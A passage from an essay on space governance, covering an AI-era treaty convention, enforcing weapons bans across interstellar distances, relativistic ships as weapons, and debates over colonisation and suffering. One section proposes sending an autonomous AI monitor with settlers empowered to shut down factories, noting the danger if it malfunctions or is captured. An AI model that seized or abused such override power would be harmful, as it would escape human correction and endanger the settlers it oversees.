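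MacAskill's convention has one of the same weaknesses, because the leading state would have to stop something it is already doing. However, a one-month pause is a much smaller sacrifice than one of five or ten years, and the United States would run the convention. Tubman's exceptions may be the more useful precedent. He wanted a general pause in which states could approve particular projects in advance. Governments could apply the same approach to large-scale industry beyond Earth orbit, where they have nothing yet to shut down.

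### Would the leading state sign?

Critics of MacAskill's convention say that the leading country could take everything by pressing ahead, so it has no reason to stop and negotiate. He replies that an agreement would make rivals less likely to steal its AI models, cut off its supplies or attack before it became too strong. Political leaders might also fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own positions. And the gains would be large enough that a state could share them and still be enormously rich. In Forethought's longer essay, he argues that a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and otherwise nothing.

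This last argument holds as long as the leader is unsure of winning. If its chance of getting everything rose to 99 percent, the guaranteed 80 percent would look much less attractive, and the threats from rivals would fade at about the same time. A leading state therefore has the strongest reasons to sign while it might still lose, which again favours an early agreement.

Even if the leader signed, it might later be strong enough to ignore its promises. MacAskill says the leader might choose to keep them, or might agree to develop AI further only through an international collaboration, which would make the promises easier to enforce. The collaboration is the better safeguard because it would not rely on the leader's goodwill alone.

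He makes a stronger case that distrust need not prevent a deal. The League of Nations and the UN disappointed many of their supporters, but he points out that narrower agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention have done better. The Antarctic, space and seabed treaties also support this claim, because the two superpowers signed all three during the Cold War.

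### Companies in space

Companies now launch most of the objects that go into space, so an agreement between governments may seem to leave out the main actors. Government space budgets total about $70 billion, less than a quarter of the private industry's value. 80,000 Hours warns that seriously delaying expansion into space may need more multilateral agreement than is feasible, partly because companies have so much to gain by going ahead.

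Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and rockets take off from some country's territory. If the main launching states agreed on a limit, they could write it into their licences. A company might look for a more permissive government, but it would still need somewhere to launch from.

Launch licences would become less useful if machines in space could build more machines from local materials. A company could turn one licensed launch into a thousand factories, and the government that licensed it would have no say over the later ones. The government would have to set conditions on the first launch, for example by requiring the machines to stop copying themselves at a certain number. Other governments would then want to check that the machines would stop, which might mean inspecting the company's software as well as its cargo.

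### Early rules and strained law

In the 1950s, some American officials thought it was too soon to write laws for space. *The Province of All Mankind* quotes Chester Ward, the US Navy's chief lawyer, who wrote seven months before Sputnik that legislators could not write a highway code without knowing how modern cars performed. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, thought hasty rules would cause conflicts. NASA's lawyer John Johnson told Congress in March 1959 that eminent scholars had revised their recommendations several times in a few years.

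Their warning applies better to some rules than to others. Banning military bases on the Moon required little knowledge of what the bases would be like, and the ban still makes sense almost sixty years later. The Moon Agreement's plan for mining required facts about costs and markets that nobody had in 1979. For resources, governments could agree first on general principles or on terms that expire. Sweden's delegate to the UN committee in 1966 thought the space treaty had benefited because states had adopted its main principles as non-binding resolutions three years earlier.

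Existing space law may also be too weak to support new rules. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the treaty has weak enforcement, depends on the goodwill of its parties, and is under "unsustainable pressures" from public and private interests. The paper proposes starting by recognising space in law as an environment, and points to peaceful agreements for looking after other shared environments.

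Antarctica offers some support for this approach, since governments banned mining there through an environmental agreement after their mining convention had failed. But the public cared about protecting Antarctica's penguins and seals. Support for protecting lifeless asteroids may be harder to win, especially from governments that have just become able to make solar panels from them.

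## Keeping a ban across interstellar distances

The fourth premise is that if governments agree in time and keep the solar system free of weapons, their ban would also hold between settlements around other stars. The old treaties have never been tested over interstellar distances, because every spacecraft that states have launched is still close enough for a radio signal from Earth to reach it within about a day.

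The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is 4.4 light-years away, or about 42 trillion kilometres. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) describes two possible ways to reach another star. Breakthrough Starshot would use a laser to push hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri. Worldships, which are far more speculative, would carry small populations on voyages lasting several generations. Nobody has built either, and an AI-driven expansion would probably send machines first.

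### How far the existing treaties reach

The Moon Agreement applies only within the solar system, but the Outer Space Treaty has no outer limit. Haqq-Misra concludes that the Outer Space Treaty's rules on free access and non-appropriation also apply beyond the solar system, although its drafters regarded interstellar travel as a remote possibility. On the same reading, a party to the treaty may not build a military base or install a nuclear weapon on a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri.

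The treaty is weaker during the voyage because Article IV's rule on peaceful use applies only to celestial bodies, though Haqq-Misra describes it as covering everything beyond Earth orbit. A ship between the stars may therefore carry conventional weapons and even test them. It could not lawfully carry a nuclear warhead, because Article IV also bans stationing nuclear weapons in space. Lawyers don't count a missile that only passes through space as stationed there, but a warhead kept aboard a ship for decades surely would be.

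The bigger difficulty is that the treaty binds states on Earth. Article VI makes each state responsible for supervising its companies in space, and Article VIII gives it jurisdiction over the craft it registers and their personnel. These rules suit the crew that leaves Earth better than they suit its great-grandchildren, and they hardly apply to a ship those descendants build from local ore, since no state launched or registered it. Haqq-Misra thinks continuous supervision may be impractical even for settlers on Mars. In its terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX already asks customers to recognise Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. A contract can't release the United States from Article VI, but settlers further away might make a similar claim.

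A settlement that became independent might not inherit the ban either. Former colonies on Earth could usually choose which of the colonial power's treaties to keep. The governments that authorise the first ships would do better to write the ban into the settlement's own law before anyone leaves.

If a settlement consists of machines that still obey a government on Earth, that government remains responsible for them, but its orders take 4.4 years to reach Alpha Centauri. Legal notices take just as long. A party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, so the settlement would first hear of a withdrawal 3.4 years after it took effect.

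### A violation at Alpha Centauri

Imagine that settlers at Alpha Centauri finish a banned weapon. Light from the event takes 4.4 years to reach Earth. If the founding states immediately send a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, it needs another 44 years to get there. In general, a response arrives after

T = d/c + d/v,

where d is the distance, c the speed of light and v the speed of the ship. Here T is 48.4 years. For Gliese 581, a star 20.4 light-years away, it is about 224 years. A radio message would reach Alpha Centauri 8.8 years after the violation, but it could only protest or threaten.

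The United States carried out inspections in Antarctica in January 2026, and governments were discussing them by May. If the inspectors had found a missile, other governments could have sent a ship that same season. The inspectors could also go inside buildings, whereas a telescope on Earth could detect only very large or bright objects at Alpha Centauri.

The violators could do a great deal in 48 years. If their industry grew as fast as in the earlier example, it would go from using the Earth's share of sunlight to using a whole star's output before the ship sent to enforce the ban was a third of the way there. The ship's equipment would by then be out of date.

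With the numbers used earlier for Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal without inspectors can survive a temptation, G, of up to 110 if a secret effort to arm is certain to be detected before it succeeds. If there is no chance of detection in time, the limit falls to 20. Observers on Earth cannot detect a weapon in time if settlers can finish it in less than 4.4 years, because news takes that long to reach Earth. But distance may also reduce G, since a weapon is worth less against a neighbour it cannot reach for decades.

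The founding states could avoid the delay by sending an inspector with the settlers, probably an AI system because it would have to work for centuries. If it could only report to Earth, its reports would arrive 4.4 years late, so to stop a violation it would need the power to shut down a factory or disable a ship on its own authority.

Such a system might keep the ban in force, but the settlers could find it very hard to correct a mistake in the rules, a danger that led MacAskill to call for renewal clauses. A monitor that could override a whole settlement would also be a serious threat if it malfunctioned or someone captured it. The founding states could reduce the danger by limiting the monitor to a few physical acts, such as cutting power to a launcher. They could also let the settlers overrule it through a slow vote, but the settlers could then end the ban the same way.

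### When the ship is the weapon

A ship fast enough to reach another star in a human lifetime is dangerous even if it carries no weapons. The kinetic energy of a mass m is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

A one-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. This is roughly 100 megatons of TNT, about twice the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever tested. A million-tonne worldship at the same speed would carry a million times as much energy, close to common estimates for the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

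A faster ship also gives its target less warning. Light from the launch reaches a target at distance d after d/c years, and a ship travelling at speed v arrives after d/v years, so the target has d/v − d/c years to prepare. The table gives the figures for a ship sent from Alpha Centauri to the solar system, ignoring the time it takes to accelerate.

| Speed | Energy per tonne | Travel time | Longest possible warning |
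|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 1 megaton | 440 years | 436 years |
| 10% | 108 megatons | 44 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 3,300 megatons | 8.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 27,800 megatons | 4.9 years | 6 months |

The target gets the full warning only if it sees the launch. A probe that coasts with its engine off might go unnoticed until much later. The energy figures can also overstate the harm, since a small probe would break up high in the Earth's atmosphere. A habitat in space or a base on an airless moon would not have an atmosphere to protect it.

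Interstellar ships are hard to classify under Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. On energy alone, a one-tonne probe at a tenth of light speed would meet the UN's 1948 definition of a weapon of mass destruction. Applying that definition to every fast ship would ban travel to other stars. Applying it only to ships intended as weapons would require other governments to know the owner's intentions. The question of whether to allow peaceful nuclear explosions in Antarctica raised the same problem in 1959.

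### Limits on speed, course and braking

Governments could instead regulate how ships move, whatever their purpose. A speed limit is probably the most useful rule. Lowering the maximum from 90 percent of light speed to 10 percent would cut the energy of each tonne by a factor of more than 250 and lengthen the longest possible warning from six months to 40 years. Observers could probably measure a large ship's speed while its engine was running. This would reveal little about its cargo, so the owner would have less reason to resist than with an onboard inspection.

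A rule about a ship's course is easier to evade. Such a rule might require every ship to aim 150 million kilometres to one side of any inhabited place until it has slowed down. At a tenth of light speed, a ship one month from arrival could cancel that margin by adding a sideways speed of about 57 kilometres a second. A ship that can brake from that speed can shed 30,000 kilometres a second, so it could easily make the turn. The rule would work better for probes with weak engines or none, which keep whatever course the launcher gives them.

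A braking rule would help with ships that mean to stop. Suppose a ship must start to slow down a tenth of a light-year from its destination, a year before it would arrive at full speed. If it didn't, people at the destination would see the failure about five weeks later and have nearly eleven months left to scatter dust across its path. At the ship's speed, each gram of dust would hit with the energy of about 108 tonnes of TNT.

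These rules could not replace a list of banned weapons. They would not stop settlers from building nuclear missiles for use within their own star system. They also do not cover launching equipment, although a laser that can push probes to another star could presumably damage satellites. The founding states could enforce the rules only on ships leaving the solar system and would depend on the settlers to enforce them on ships flying toward it.

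### Does expansion lead to war?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney would avoid these problems by delaying expansion. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he supports using space to monitor arms control and protect Earth from asteroids, but opposes colonies and the mining of other worlds. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022) summarises his reasons. Colonies might fight one another or Earth, and someone might steer an asteroid into a planet. Colonists might eventually evolve into beings with little in common with humanity. Deudney doubts that institutions able to prevent such disasters would develop in time. He told Crawford that he wanted to postpone expansion for "at least the next several centuries", not keep people on Earth forever.

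Deudney's policy is in effect a preventive ban on settlement. It would be easier to verify than a weapons ban, because observers would only have to watch for departures and new construction. But states accepted the old bans partly because they did not much want the weapons they gave up, whereas Deudney asks them to give up most of the resources in the solar system for centuries.

Torres's 2018 *Nautilus* essay, "Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space", drew on Deudney's work before the book appeared and applied a similar argument to interstellar settlement. It argues that scattered populations would become different species through natural selection and, even more, through technological changes to their bodies and minds. They would also develop different cultures, religions and political systems. Eventually, some might be unable to communicate with others or might doubt that the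 others were conscious. Each would then suspect that its neighbours' defences were preparations for an attack, and would arm in response. Scholars of international relations call this spiral a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

Torres considers two ways to prevent war, a common government and deterrence. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a common government for individuals who cannot trust one another, but Torres rejects it for space because police and courts that respond decades late cannot keep order. Deterrence also seems unlikely to work. With perhaps billions of species, a victim might not know whom to retaliate against, and new weapons have often arrived before any defence against them. A peaceful civilisation might therefore strike first out of fear. Torres concludes that colonising space could make human extinction more likely.

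*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres's paper in the same journal, calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". It describes a greater concern, that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

Torres is right that a police force would take a long time to arrive but doesn't consider that an attack would take just as long. If a civilisation attacked Alpha Centauri from Earth at a tenth of light speed, the victim would have up to 40 years to prepare, and the attacker would not know for more than 48 years whether the attack had worked. The two would also have little to fight over, since each would have a star's energy nearby. The first settlements would be few enough that a victim could make a good guess at who had attacked it. The problem of billions of species would arise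 only much later.

A ban may not need a common government to hold. The United States and the Soviet Union had none when they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and neither is known to have broken the agreement. But each could watch the other's launches and respond quickly. Settlements light-years apart would also have no common government, and they would lack that early warning.

For some weapons, even a rare violation of a ban would be intolerable. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that once there are many independent actors, a catastrophe that could end a galactic civilisation is almost inevitable unless extremely effective governance prevents it. The examples include self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a speculative scenario in which an extreme experiment could tip the universe into a more stable state, starting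 a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each settlement has a chance p of causing such a disaster in a century, the chance that at least one of n settlements does so in t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ.

If p is one in ten thousand, a single settlement has a 1 percent chance of causing the disaster over 100 centuries. For a thousand settlements, the chance is more than 99.99 percent. The formula assumes that settlements behave independently and never learn to be safer, and nobody knows whether anything could destroy a galaxy. If something could, a ban would have to hold everywhere. Vance said in 1967 that a few undetected warheads in orbit would not matter, but that assurance would not extend to a danger of this kind.

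### Crawford's federation

Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees with Deudney that an anarchic expansion would be dangerous. But he blames the anarchy, which already exists on Earth and which governments will have to overcome anyway to deal with nuclear weapons and pandemics. He proposes a federation in which a common government handles only matters its members cannot manage separately. It could grow out of a stronger United Nations and a world space agency. New colonies would belong to it from their founding, so they would never become foreign threats.

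His model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 and avoided war among them with, as he says, one significant exception. He measures distance in communication time, an idea he takes from Deudney, to answer the objection that the solar system is too big. A message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. In 1787, a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks.

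The answer works for the solar system, which is all Crawford claims, but Alpha Centauri is more than 7,000 times as far away as Pluto. If a letter to Georgia took three weeks, a message to Alpha Centauri would take about 76 times as long. His exception also matters because Washington held the union together in the 1860s by sending armies that could reach the South in days or weeks.

Deudney draws his own comparison with the British Empire, where attempts at federation failed. Crawford finds the analogy "rather forced", and he may be right within the solar system. Between stars, though, it seems to fit better than the American one, because distant colonies tend to run their own affairs.

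One part of Crawford's plan could still work over such distances. New American states began with their own constitutions and courts, so Washington did not have to enforce every rule from afar. Settlers could likewise leave with a constitution that bans the same weapons and local courts to apply it. The founding states could not make later generations keep that constitution, but they could refuse to authorise a ship whose settlers had not adopted one.

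### Haqq-Misra's three tests

Haqq-Misra's first test for comparing proposals like these is whether they fit the Outer Space Treaty. He does not rule out those that fail, because states may have left the treaty or begun to ignore it by the time anyone travels to other stars.

The second test uses three lessons from the history of the seabed, Antarctica and the Moon Agreement: major spacefaring states will resist new international bodies with authority over them, some will refuse any compulsory sharing of resources, and new space treaties will not attract enough of these states to matter. Haqq-Misra calls these lessons a working hypothesis that later events could disprove.

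The third test is whether a system of government is technically possible, politically reachable from the present, and sustainable with what the settlement can produce. He expects communication delays to force some local autonomy on any interstellar mission.

A weapons ban passes the first test easily, since it would mostly repeat Article IV. It does less well on the second because, although it needs no sharing of resources and no powerful new authority, it would still be a new space treaty. Governments could avoid the need for a treaty by putting the same terms in their launch licences or in a political declaration like the Artemis Accords, though both are easier to abandon. Whether the ban passes the third test depends on where it has to be enforced. Governments can control departures from the solar system with radars, licences and inspectors at launch sites, but they have no means of enforcing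 anything at the destination.

The fourth premise is therefore much weaker than the third. The founding states could probably keep weapons off the first ships, but whether the settlers stayed unarmed would depend mainly on what they and their neighbours wanted, and on any machines sent to restrain them.

### Permission to leave

MacAskill suggests requiring international agreement for claims outside the solar system, a rule that would apply at the point where the founding states have the most control. In a Forethought essay, he says the same condition could apply to travel, or new space laws could allow such travel only if others verify that it is for science and not for acquiring resources. He includes this in a list of ideas that he says "aren't deeply vetted".

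The rule would be much easier to check than a ban at the destination. A large ship would take years to build and would be visible from Earth within hours of leaving. The founding states could also do something about it. A ship travelling at a tenth of light speed needs 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, so a pursuer twice as fast could leave up to 22 years later and still get there first. (The pursuer would break a speed limit set at a tenth of light speed, so the agreement would need an exception for enforcement.)

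The exemption for science would cause more trouble, because a scientific label can be misleading, as the court ruling on Japan's Antarctic whaling showed. A probe's design would be better evidence than its owner's statements. A probe with no brakes cannot stop to mine or settle anything, so it is more likely to be scientific, but it would also do the most damage in a collision. Very small probes largely avoid this danger. One gram at a fifth of light speed carries the energy of about 440 tonnes of TNT, less than a thousandth of what the one-tonne probe carries. Inspectors would still have to check that a larger probe carried no self-copying machine.

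Moorhouse, who wrote about the intelligence explosion with MacAskill, says in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the main case for working on space does not depend on binding international treaties, because "we shouldn't expect them to hold". A single successful violator of a condition on departure could found a settlement that the others might never be able to remove. Still, such a condition requires less of a treaty than a permanent ban among the stars does, because it would have to hold only while the founding states were still neighbours and could watch one another.

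### Suffering that a weapons ban would not prevent

Even a weapons ban that worked perfectly could leave terrible things lawful. In *Thoughts on space colonisation*, Baumann (2020) worries that large-scale expansion could create far more beings able to suffer, though he is not much troubled by exploration or small colonies. He sees the technological capacity to cause suffering as a greater danger than settlement itself. For example, a settlement might run billions of conscious programs in misery for profit. None of the four treaties would forbid this, because they regulate what states do to one another.

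Inspectors would find cruelty to programs harder to detect than a missile, because they know what a warhead is made of but have no agreed test for whether a program suffers. The weapons ban might even make this cruelty harder to stop, since settlements that had kept the ban would have no force to send against a cruel neighbour.

Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* examines such risks and argues for holding back. Commenting online as Caleb, Peppiatt writes that no one should begin effectively irreversible colonisation until someone has demonstrated reliable constraints on suffering. The examples include self-copying probes, colonies capable of further expansion and capsules of microbes sent to seed life around other stars. None of these is a weapon, so a treaty against them would need its own definitions.

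Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, also thinks that colonising space is more likely to increase suffering than to reduce it. But he accepts that many people care deeply about doing it, and suggests that those who want to reduce suffering should let them go ahead in exchange for stronger safeguards. The founding states could make the same bargain when they decide whether to let a ship leave, but they would have little to offer once it had gone.
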